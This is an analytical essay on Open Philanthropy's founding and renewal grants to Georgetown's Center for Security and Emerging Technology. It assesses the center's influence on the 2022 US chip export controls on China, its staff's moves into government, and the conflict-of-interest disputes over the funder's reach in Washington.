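# Open Philanthropy's 2021 renewal grant to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and what it bought in US policy

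## The grants and the reasons given for them

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. It advises policymakers, mostly in Washington, on how new technologies affect national and international security, and has focused mainly on artificial intelligence from the start. CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the risks of AI. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with another $38.92 million over three years. Whether the renewal did any good depends mostly on CSET's part in the US controls on chip exports to China, what its staff went on to do in government, and its own research into AI safety.

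Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures was still the main funder when Berger (2025) looked back on the organisation's first decade in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It made AI risk a priority in 2016, and by March 2019, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, it had given the field over $110 million, half of it through the CSET grant.

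The idea for CSET came from its first director, Jason Matheny. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Earlier he had worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that promotes meat grown without animals. This mix of experience mattered to Open Philanthropy, whose page on the founding grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes him as unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, broadly in sympathy with the staff's interest in doing as much good as possible with the money, and experienced in government. Staff had checked his reputation with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, who spoke on background and are not named on the page.

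### The case for the founding grant

The 2019 argument starts from a forecast that if AI research keeps moving quickly, governments will face growing demands to act, through large funding decisions or regulation. Their actions could greatly change both the benefits and the risks of AI, but whether for better or worse depends on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. A funder that doesn't know which policy is right can still try to ensure that policymakers have good advice. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for the funder, told Inside Philanthropy that he and his colleagues had noticed a lot of demand for such advice in Washington. They thought Matheny's team was better placed than anyone to supply it.

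In making its case, Open Philanthropy also took a position on what the advice should be. It held that officials in national security and foreign policy often care too much about technological superiority, a view it shared with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig had set out this view in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

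Danzig grants that superiority helps to deter attacks, but deterrence only works on people who mean harm, so it doesn't prevent accidents. Complex, opaque and novel systems will produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", his term for properties of a whole system that no single component has. His example is the First World War, which he sees as a consequence of how powers had adapted to new technology. New technology also spreads soon after one country invents it, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money for safety. So the harder the US military pushes ahead, the more the number of dangerous systems in the world will grow, and the more ways they will interact. Danzig thinks keeping a human in the loop helps little and will help less over time. He wants the military to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and he wants the United States to work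 with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

Open Philanthropy applied this to AI. It expected some of the most important risks to be accidents or emergent effects, such as an arms race, or a crisis in which each side fears it must strike first or lose the chance. It thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse. Advice that made US policymakers keener to outpace rivals but no more careful about accidents would therefore be a failure by the funder's own reasoning.

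Open Philanthropy had already funded Danzig's work on the report, though. In August 2017 it gave the Center for a New American Security $260,000 so that he could revise and publish the manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Helen Toner, who later became CSET's first director of strategy, investigated that grant. In September 2018 Open Philanthropy added $400,352 for him to take the ideas to more officials at home and abroad. Danzig had drafted the manuscript before the first of these grants, so the money cannot have determined its conclusion. But the same funder had paid to finish and spread the report, which weakens it as independent support for the CSET grant. A footnote on the CSET page discloses only the outreach.

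### What could go wrong

Open Philanthropy listed four risks. Good advice on emerging technology is hard to give, and advanced AI was so poorly understood that the grant might be too early. CSET might do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and so prompting premature regulation. New organisations face unforeseen problems. CSET also depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that if he left, it "would need to reconsider our support for, and alignment with," CSET's plans.

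The mention of alignment makes this a worry about priorities as well as management. A successor might run CSET well but care less than Matheny did about accidents and arms races, and more about what policymakers in Washington already wanted to know.

Open Philanthropy presented only one of the listed risks, premature regulation, as something that could leave the world worse off than no grant at all. It presented the others mainly as ways for the money to achieve little, a risk it routinely accepted. It called the grant "an excellent bet" within its framework of hits-based giving, which means accepting that many grants will fail in the hope that a few succeed on a very large scale. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, had written in 2016 that Open Philanthropy would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the average of all possible results,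 weighted by their probabilities. In an example from Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, spending $1 million to prevent 500 deaths with certainty is exactly as promising as spending $1 million for a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of doing nothing.

The sum comes out differently when a grant can do damage. Muehlhauser worked through an example in December 2020, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit:

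0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

Now suppose that a third of those failures are really harms of the same size as the benefit:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but its expected value is halved. If the chance of harm rises to 40%, the expected value is zero, however large the units are.

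Muehlhauser calls the underlying problem sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm in the long run. The essay is about transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and Muehlhauser had met the problem more often there than in some of the funder's other fields. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might favour AI development in states with lower safety standards. Faster progress might help, because growth makes politics less of a fight over shares, or it might leave too little time to prepare. The funder had no concrete list of policy goals because its expectations about their effects were still changing.

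It therefore put much of its money where it did not have to choose a policy: into research on which goals are worth pursuing, into people entering the field, and into advice and training for governments. CSET was an example of advice and training, especially on competition between great powers over technology. (The funder did back a few goals it had come to trust, such as better methods for gaining assurance that advanced AI systems will work as intended.)

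Paying for advice may not escape the problem. If a CSET researcher persuades an official to adopt a rule, the rule's long-run effect is just as uncertain as if the funder had lobbied for it. The funder has to believe that well-informed officials choose good rules noticeably more often than badly informed ones do. That seems plausible, but nobody had tested it on AI policy. Muehlhauser was modest about the returns so far. His essay lists work that had probably improved the odds of a good outcome, including Danzig's report, CSET's newsletter and a 2020 analysis of semiconductor supply chains by Saif Khan of CSET. He adds in a footnote that each had presumably helped "by only a very small amount", and that some uncertainty typically remained about whether the effect was good or bad.

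Muehlhauser illustrated what a hit might look like with a case from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on controlling those weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter stayed afterwards to draft legislation with the senators' aides, and later that year Nunn and Lugar introduced what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet states. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

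The example would naturally appeal to a funder about to spend tens of millions on a think tank. Muehlhauser offered it only as proof that governing a technology can have a very large effect, not as a sign that AI resembles loose warheads or that arms control for AI was urgent. The essay's footnotes contain another reason for caution. According to an account Carter later wrote with William Perry, the senators and their staff were already "working on a similar scheme" when Carter came to brief them. Nunn, however, recalled that the report had an "astounding effect". So even in this example, it is hard to say how much the foundations' money contributed to the law.

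### The renewal

In March 2021 Matheny left CSET for three posts in the Biden White House, all dealing with technology and national security. FedScoop reported that Dewey Murdick, CSET's director of data science, took over as interim director. The founding grant was a little over two years into its five-year term, and Matheny's departure was the one event that Open Philanthropy had said would make it reconsider.

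Two months before, Open Philanthropy had given CSET an extra $8 million in general support, which a grantee may spend on its work as a whole rather than on one agreed project. The page for that grant still listed Matheny as leader. The renewal followed in August, also as general support. Open Philanthropy's page for it has four sentences, covering the amount and term, a one-line description of CSET, the hope that the money will augment the original support (particularly for work on security and AI), and a reference to the January grant. The wording is close to January's, but without the sentence about Matheny. The page contains no mention of Murdick, no account of what CSET had achieved, and no hint of whether the funder had reconsidered.

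A short grant page is weak evidence of anything by itself. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, explained that staff would no longer write in detail about every grant, because doing so took a great deal of time and, in policy work, could help a grantee's opponents anticipate its plans. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, looked at the largest grant in each of the funder's 30 focus areas and found that 23 had a single paragraph of explanation. One commenter on Grilo's post had seen some of the internal analyses, thought they were "pretty good" and expected that publishing them would mainly invite fault-finding. Other commenters pointed to GiveWell, which publishes its reasoning, revises it after criticism and keeps its reputation.

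A narrower complaint applies to CSET, regardless of how much openness one wants from funders in general. Open Philanthropy had publicly named a condition under which it would reconsider. That condition was met, and Open Philanthropy then committed $38.92 million, nearly three times the average of the grants Grilo examined, without saying publicly whether it had reconsidered. It may well have done so thoroughly in private, but *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, its review of the year by Karnofsky and Berger, records only that support for CSET continued.

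Open Philanthropy could easily have given reasons for renewing its support under a new director. One of CSET's goals on the 2019 grant page was to prepare its people for key roles in the policy community, and Matheny met it about as fully as anyone could when he left for the White House after two years as director. Open Philanthropy also already knew his successor, Murdick, whom it had listed first among the founding team in 2019. But it had praised Matheny for a particular and unusual set of concerns, and it did not say on the renewal page whether it thought Murdick shared them.

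The publicly stated reasons came from CSET. On August 25, 2021, it announced that its total funding had passed $100 million and presented the money as a vote of confidence in its work and its "policy outcomes" (CSET 2021). It had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and produced more than 120 reports. The White House, the National Security Commission on AI, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and several think tanks had cited its research. Former staff were working at the National Security Council and in Congress, among other places. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first funding "was basically a risk" and that the new grant was "validation".

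One of the risks in 2019 was that new centres often struggle to get going, and these figures show that CSET got going fast. They are much weaker evidence that the grant achieved its purpose. A citation in a White House report shows that somebody there found the work useful, but not that it changed a decision, let alone that the change made an accident or an arms race less likely. Some of the citations also came from organisations with ties to CSET or its funder. Matheny had been a member of the National Security Commission on AI, and the Center for a New American Security, which is on CSET's list of think tanks, had received grants from Open Philanthropy.

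General support freed researchers from short-term deliverables. Murdick told The Hoya that the model worked because this let them look for the problems "most relevant to people in Washington". Open Philanthropy, however, funded CSET because of transformative AI. These priorities will sometimes lead to the same topic, but when they don't, general support lets CSET choose what to study.

### The sums

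| Grant from Open Philanthropy | Amount | Stated term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019, founding grant | $55,000,000 | Five years | $11.0 million |
| January 2021, supplement | $8,000,000 | None | – |
| August 2021, renewal | $38,920,000 | Three years | $13.0 million |
| Total | $101,920,000 | | |

CSET announced the renewal as an increase of $42 million. That is $3.08 million more than Open Philanthropy's figure of $38.92 million, which matches the entry in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Adding the January supplement to the renewal gives $46.92 million, which exceeds CSET's figure. Adding instead the $2 million that CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity received in November 2019, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, gives only $40.92 million, and CSET attributed the whole increase to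 Open Philanthropy anyway. Neither CSET's announcement nor the funder's grant pages explain the gap, which is about 3% of the total and does not affect the argument.

The renewal's nominal rate was $13 million a year, about 18% more than the founding grant's $11 million, but the two grants overlapped. The founding grant had more than two years left in August 2021, so if both paid out on schedule, CSET would have had about $24 million a year until early 2024. CSET itself described the funding as covering 2019 to 2025, and the total spread evenly over those seven years comes to about $14.6 million a year. Either way, Open Philanthropy increased its commitment five months after Matheny left, when CSET was in no danger of running out of money and the funder could have waited to see what his successor would do.

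## The controls on chip exports to China

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Earlier export controls covered some of this trade, but according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, they left out graphics processors, the chips most often used to train AI, and officials approved most applications for export licences. CSET had urged the department to control chipmaking equipment since January 2019, the month the center opened. If Open Philanthropy's money had a large effect on any US policy, it was probably on these controls.

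### CSET's argument

Matheny (2019) assessed possible targets for export controls in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, a letter to the Commerce Department. He considered AI software a poor target because it is easy to copy and hard to define in law. He considered AI chips a poor target too, at least for the time being, because a ban would push China to make its own. Chipmaking equipment was more promising, because firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produced about 94% of it, and the machines are so complex and fragile that China would struggle to copy or smuggle them.

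Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, singled out photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the most advanced kind, extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost more than $100 million each. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next best kind, argon fluoride immersion machines, which print chips from the 45-nanometre generation down to 7 nanometres (a smaller number means a newer generation). Khan expected that without either kind, and without US and Japanese tools for other steps, China's factories would end up at 90 nanometres at best, while leading AI chips were at 16 nanometres or below. The photolithography machines were already on export control lists, so the proposal was mostly for governments to refuse licences they had been granting.

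Khan and Flynn (2020) estimated the effect in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Chinese firms had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, or 3% when newer generations were given more weight. Once China had lost all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below, those shares would fall to 10.6% and 0.2%. Khan and Flynn expected equipment makers to lose little in the long run, because world demand for chips would stay the same and factories elsewhere would buy the machines to meet it.

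Refusing to sell China chipmaking equipment was the first step, since China would then still have to buy its advanced chips abroad. The second step was to refuse chips to particular customers, such as the military and the surveillance agencies, while letting everyone else buy them. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, pointed out that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on US and allied chips, while the state's subsidies to its own chip industry came to about $15 billion. A broad ban on chips could therefore do the US industry irreparable harm. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, added that banning chips without first controlling equipment would give China a reason to build its own industry and the means to do so.

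By June 2022 CSET had reason to doubt that the second step would work. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 24 public contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by US companies, and found no orders for high-end chips from Chinese designers. The military often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which US restrictions on military buyers did not easily reach. The sample was small, but it showed that the military could get round a list of forbidden customers. CSET proposed that the United States and its allies control chips by their technical features instead. It still opposed an embargo on chips to China, and left open whether Washington should try to manage the military's access at all.

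### How the rule came about

*Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), a history based on interviews with 33 former officials, reports that many of Biden's technology advisers had developed their thinking at institutes such as CSET before they took office. They included Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC). The NSC's technology staff believed that AI improved so steeply with computing power that small early restrictions would have large effects later. By the summer of 2021 they had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper, which the NSC's Principals Committee approved, and by the end of the year they had a first plan for the controls.

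The decision then took most of a year. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought that China would catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology for longer, partly to give Washington leverage in later negotiations over AI. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, leaned the same way, and chipmakers, above all Nvidia, lobbied hard against the plan. Biden sided with the NSC. China's angry response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 settled the timing. One official told Carnegie that the response "enabled us to pull the trigger".

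Each side was in effect defending half of CSET's argument. The NSC wanted to deny China chipmaking equipment, and the Treasury wanted to keep selling China chips so that it would stay dependent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), shows how far the NSC won.

| | CSET's advice, 2019–2021 | The October 2022 rule |
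|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese-owned factories | Refuse licences | Presume refusal for factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or advanced memory chips |
| Equipment for foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt existing factories that follow allied controls on chips | Decide case by case |
| Advanced AI chips | Sell to civilian buyers, refuse military and surveillance users | Presume refusal for nearly all buyers in China |
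| Allies | Act jointly, and alone only in narrow cases | Act alone, after consulting allies |

The controls applied only to chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank. These included the chips that companies link by the thousand to train large models, but not those in games consoles. CSIS called the licence requirement for the controlled chips a ban in practice, and described the policy as a whole as "strangling with an intent to kill".

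On chips, the rule was closer to CSET's advice than the table suggests. Flynn had objected to controlling chips without controlling equipment, and the department controlled both at once. In September 2022, when only the chip restrictions were public, critics had raised much the same objection, arguing that Nvidia's lost sales would go to Chinese designers, who would use the money to catch up. CSIS thought this was a sound objection to chip restrictions alone, but the October rule also cut those designers off from the factories and machines they would need. The rule's performance threshold was also the kind of control CSET had proposed in June. The real departures from CSET's advice were the refusal of civilian buyers and the decision to go ahead without allies.

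The government refused civilian buyers because it no longer believed it could tell them from military ones. CSIS and CSET had drawn different lessons from a ban in the mid-2010s on selling Intel's Xeon processors to Chinese supercomputer centres. Matheny and Flynn cited the TaihuLight supercomputer, which became the fastest in the world after the ban led China to replace Intel's chips with its own. CSIS cited the National University of Defense Technology, which kept building supercomputers with banned Xeons by buying them through shell companies. A wider ban makes such evasion less likely, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers more customers.

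### How much credit is due

CSET probably influenced the equipment controls. Its former staff helped design them, and its research supplied an answer to the Treasury. According to Carnegie, work by CSET and the National Security Commission on AI showed that China lacked the expertise to build the machines, which relied on American technology. But Carnegie doesn't trace any decision to a specific CSET paper. Its interviewees were also describing their own achievements, and it warns readers about "perhaps self-aggrandizements".

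Others were also pushing for controls. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2020 the Trump administration required factories anywhere in the world to get a licence before using US equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC complied, which showed that the legal tool worked, and the Biden administration used it again in 2022. The Pentagon was worried that China's armed forces were catching up.

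The National Security Commission on AI also recommended equipment controls, preferably with the Dutch and Japanese (Abdelhady 2020, *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*). So did the Center for a New American Security, according to CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*. Neither organization was fully independent of CSET and its funder. Even so, Washington would probably have imposed some controls on Chinese chipmaking without CSET, though they might have come later or focused less on equipment.

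The case that the renewal grant influenced the controls is much weaker than the case for the founding grant. CSET had published its whole argument for equipment controls by January 2021, seven months before the renewal. Matheny and Chhabra were already in government, and the NSC settled on its approach in the same summer that Open Philanthropy made the grant. Of the papers discussed here, only *Silicon Twist* appeared between the renewal and the rule. It could have mattered, because officials were still arguing about how far to go. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave as one reason that China's mixing of civilian and military industry made it hard to tell what a product was for. CSET had documented that problem in *Silicon Twist* four months earlier. But the first plan for the controls was older than the paper, and no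 source connects the paper to the rule. The founding grant was also still running, so even *Silicon Twist* can't be credited to the renewal alone.

### What the controls have done

The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls in October 2023 and again in 2024. The 2023 update began to take into account a chip's performance relative to its size and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. The "diffusion" rule of January 2025 was a separate measure that limited chip exports to most of the world. The Biden team introduced it to keep large clusters of chips in trusted countries, which one former official compared to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025 but left the controls on China in place.

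The US government has since loosened the controls. In December 2025 it made it possible for Nvidia to get licences to sell China its H200, a powerful data-centre chip. Many members of Congress wanted tighter controls. By April 2026 they had proposed dozens of bills to that end, none of which had passed, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

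The controls on equipment have done part of what CSET hoped. They kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, which has reportedly built its own prototype. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) puts commercial use in 2030 at the earliest. In January 2021 Khan had estimated at least a decade, while allowing for a surprise. But Chinese firms have learned to make nearly state-of-the-art chips with older machines. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres expected China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines to print millions of high-end logic chips that year, which Huawei would package into AI processors. Fedasiuk had worked on *Silicon Twist* at CSET.

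Khan and Flynn's figure of 0.2% now looks far too low, though governments never fully adopted the controls they proposed. Khan had wanted to keep immersion machines, a type of deep ultraviolet machine, from China since 2019. Defenders of the controls can fairly reply that the gap lies in the part of the advice governments followed least. But that also shows a weakness in the advice, which depended on several governments blocking profitable sales for many years.

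There is also evidence that China still wants American chips. McFaul and Bresnick, both at CSET, found hundreds of requests from the Chinese military for advanced US-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one in May 2025 for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the controls cover. Military units were also adopting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trained them on US-designed chips. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that selling China more computing power would strengthen its military. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees, arguing that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, and CSET has argued for equipment controls since 2019. The requests are evidence against the broadest version of Huang's claim, but they don't show that the chips were delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge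 that they can't estimate how many US chips the military uses.

Chinese companies have also found ways to use American technology without importing it. ByteDance and Alibaba train models on US chips in data centres in third countries, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Khan had warned in 2021 that cloud computing would leave this gap in the controls. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers have reportedly trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. McFaul and Bresnick count this as another way for US technology to help the Chinese military, and controls on hardware can do little to stop it.

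### Safety and the race

The October 2022 controls moved US policy much closer to the single-minded pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had warned in 2019 could feed an arms race. The United States had traditionally aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of China in chips, but the Biden administration now set out to make the lead as large as possible. Carnegie calls this one of the strategy's most controversial innovations. Chhabra described the result as "pushing back in the tech war" that China had waged for decades.

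CSET's version of the policy better addressed concerns about a race. Khan argued in 2021 that refusing chips to the Chinese state and military while selling them to everyone else would "preempt arms races" and spare China's wider economy. He also proposed that the United States and its allies record who bought AI chips, and cut off anyone who developed AI so unsafely that others might lower their own standards to keep up. These proposals were close to Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET.

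Khan's proposal only works while China is still a customer, because the United States can't threaten to cut off sales it has already banned. The October rule shut out Chinese developers regardless of how careful they were, so it gave them no reason to be more careful. Yellen and Adeyemo used the same logic to argue for keeping leverage, although they spoke for the Treasury and not as specialists in AI safety. A government can also offer to lift a ban in return for something, and in spring 2026 there were reports that Trump might negotiate over the chip restrictions with President Xi Jinping in Beijing.

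Biden's team replied that the leverage was disappearing anyway, because Xi was determined to replace American technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the NSC, later wrote that engagement had built up Chinese firms which then drove out their foreign competitors. China's spending plans partly support this. Khan and Flynn reported in 2020 that Beijing meant to put $150 billion into chips over ten years, but only 8% of the first $12.7 billion from one state fund had gone to equipment and materials. Well before 2022, China was pushing hard to build factories, but much less hard to build the machines inside them. If the reported prototype is real, that has changed, likely in part because of the Dutch refusal of 2019 and the American controls.

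Open Philanthropy's own emphasis has shifted too. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it was "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI". This doesn't strictly contradict the 2019 warning, which was about pursuing superiority at the expense of everything else. They also list accidental escalation during a crisis among their main worries. But they give democracies' advantage a single sentence and don't discuss how to keep it without intensifying a race.

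The controls could reduce the risk of an accident if the leading country uses the extra time to test its systems and agree on precautions with its rivals, but they could raise that risk if it only tries to extend its lead. Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks after the rule came out, so the controls did not end diplomacy between the two countries. But according to Carnegie, AI safety entered the administration's talks with China only late in Biden's term, when the controls had been in force for a year or more.

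## CSET staff in government and the dispute over the funder's influence

Several officials who designed the chip controls had come from CSET, which had aimed from the start to prepare people for policy jobs. CSET reported that by August 2021 former staff were also working in the White House science office, and current staff held fellowships in the legislative and executive branches. Critics see these moves as a way for a billionaire to gain influence in government. Whether they are right depends largely on which staff moved, when they moved, and who paid them.

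### Who left, and when

Matheny was the best known of the CSET staff who went into government. CSET announced that he would coordinate technology and national security at the NSC and serve as a deputy director of the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, had been part of CSET's founding team and directed CyberAI, its project on AI and cybersecurity. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*, he worked in the White House for all four years of Biden's term, partly as a director at the NSC. He was special adviser for AI from June 2023 to January 2025 (Legal Tech News, *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security*, 2025).

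Saif Khan's career best fits the idea of training. He had been an intellectual-property lawyer with two degrees in physics, and at CSET he became a specialist in chip policy. He later directed technology policy at the NSC and served as the commerce secretary's main adviser on AI, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*, a biography from the think tank where he now works. While at the NSC, he was no longer at CSET but held a visiting post at ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland.

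Others went to government on loan. Andrew Lohn was director for emerging technology at the NSC under a personnel agreement with CSET, according to CSET's *Andrew Lohn*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026) dates this to 2023. He has since returned to CSET and leads CyberAI. Lauren Kahn went to the Defense Department under a similar agreement, according to CSET's *Lauren Kahn*. Emily Weinstein, a research fellow who studied China's technology, became a senior adviser in the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, according to CSET's *Emily Weinstein*. She now directs the technology team at the Review Commission, which advises Congress on China.

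| Person | Government post | When | Relative to the August 2021 renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | White House, three posts | From March 2021 | Before |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC, senior director | From early 2021 | Before |
| Ben Buchanan | White House, later special adviser for AI | From early 2021 | Before |
| Saif Khan | NSC, director | From 2021 | Month not given |
| Andrew Lohn | NSC, director | 2023 | After |
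| Emily Weinstein | Commerce Department, senior adviser | Not given | Not given |
| Lauren Kahn | Defense Department, policy analyst | Not given | Not given |

The renewal cannot be credited with sending Matheny, Chhabra or Buchanan into government. It may have helped with Lohn's assignment, which fell within its three-year term, but the founding grant was also still running in 2023.

Even the founding grant probably deserves less credit than the table suggests. Matheny had already run an intelligence research agency, and Buchanan had published a book on cybersecurity and statecraft in 2017. Both could well have found jobs in the Biden administration without CSET. But CSET gave its researchers a couple of years to work out a policy before any of them had the power to carry it out. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview with the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk,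 Buchanan recalled that he and several colleagues had written about chips and AI in 2019 and 2020, so "the theory was worked out long before" the government acted.

### Who paid Buchanan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency temporarily borrow an employee from a university or nonprofit. The employer usually keeps paying the employee's salary. Whether the government reimburses the employer depends on its agreement with the agency, so a donor's money may end up covering the cost.

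The Washington Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records on Buchanan's case, which it described in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny, who stayed in the White House until June 2022, hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and asked him to help craft the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

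Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's government work under this arrangement, and Georgetown in effect lent the government his salary for a few weeks at a time. It isn't clear whose money Georgetown was lending. CSET relied on outside funding, most of it from Open Philanthropy, but Buchanan also had a teaching post at the university, and CSET has said that CyberAI began in January 2020 with money from the Hewlett Foundation. Open Philanthropy did not pay for Buchanan's government work unless the reimbursements fell short of what Georgetown spent, and the Examiner reports no shortfall.

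The records still give critics something to work with. Matheny hired a colleague from the center he had just left, and that colleague kept a job at a university where his center depended on one large donor. An official in that position has some reason to stay on good terms with the donor, even if nobody ever asks him for anything. Because the government covered his salary, Georgetown also lost no money by lending him. (In the end he did not go back to Georgetown. He now teaches at Johns Hopkins.)

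Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that Donald Trump had used it to hire AI experts too.

His earlier writing supports him on one point. In the summer of 2020 he argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power, so he already held that view when he took office. He also did not decide the policy alone. He told ChinaTalk that his own position was "always maximalist", and that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had to weigh it against other concerns. However, a donor can gain influence without instructing anyone, by looking for people who already agree with it, funding their research and making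 them easier for an administration to find. The Examiner grants that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET don't prove that anyone dictated their opinions, but objects to the extra weight that wealthy donors' preferences get.

### The investment in Anthropic

Moskovitz also had money at stake. In early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House, he was a major investor in the $124 million first funding round of Anthropic, an AI developer. Buchanan then helped design export controls that held back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. By then Moskovitz's stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million. He transferred it to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, but he had held it the whole time the Biden administration was writing and tightening the rules.

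This charge doesn't fit the founding grant, which Open Philanthropy made two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. CSET was already arguing for controls on chipmaking equipment in 2019. The charge is more plausible for the renewal, which came several months after he invested. Yet it is hard to see where his stake influenced CSET's research. A broad ban on selling AI chips to China would have suited an investor in Anthropic, because it was the measure most likely to hurt Chinese developers. CSET still opposed such a ban in June 2022, ten months after the renewal.

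That defence applies better to CSET than to its former staff, some of whom wanted a tougher policy than CSET had recommended. But Buchanan held his view of computing power before Anthropic first raised money. He also told ChinaTalk that the strongest early evidence for that view was a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI improves with more computing power. Some of that paper's authors later founded Anthropic. The link suggests that a small circle of people read each other's work and came to similar conclusions. That is a reason to seek advice from outside the circle, but it isn't evidence of corruption.

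### Fellows and the senator's letters

The public dispute began over AI fellows, most of whom were not CSET staff. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico published *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the article in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal had another, who had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards the long-term risks of AI and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

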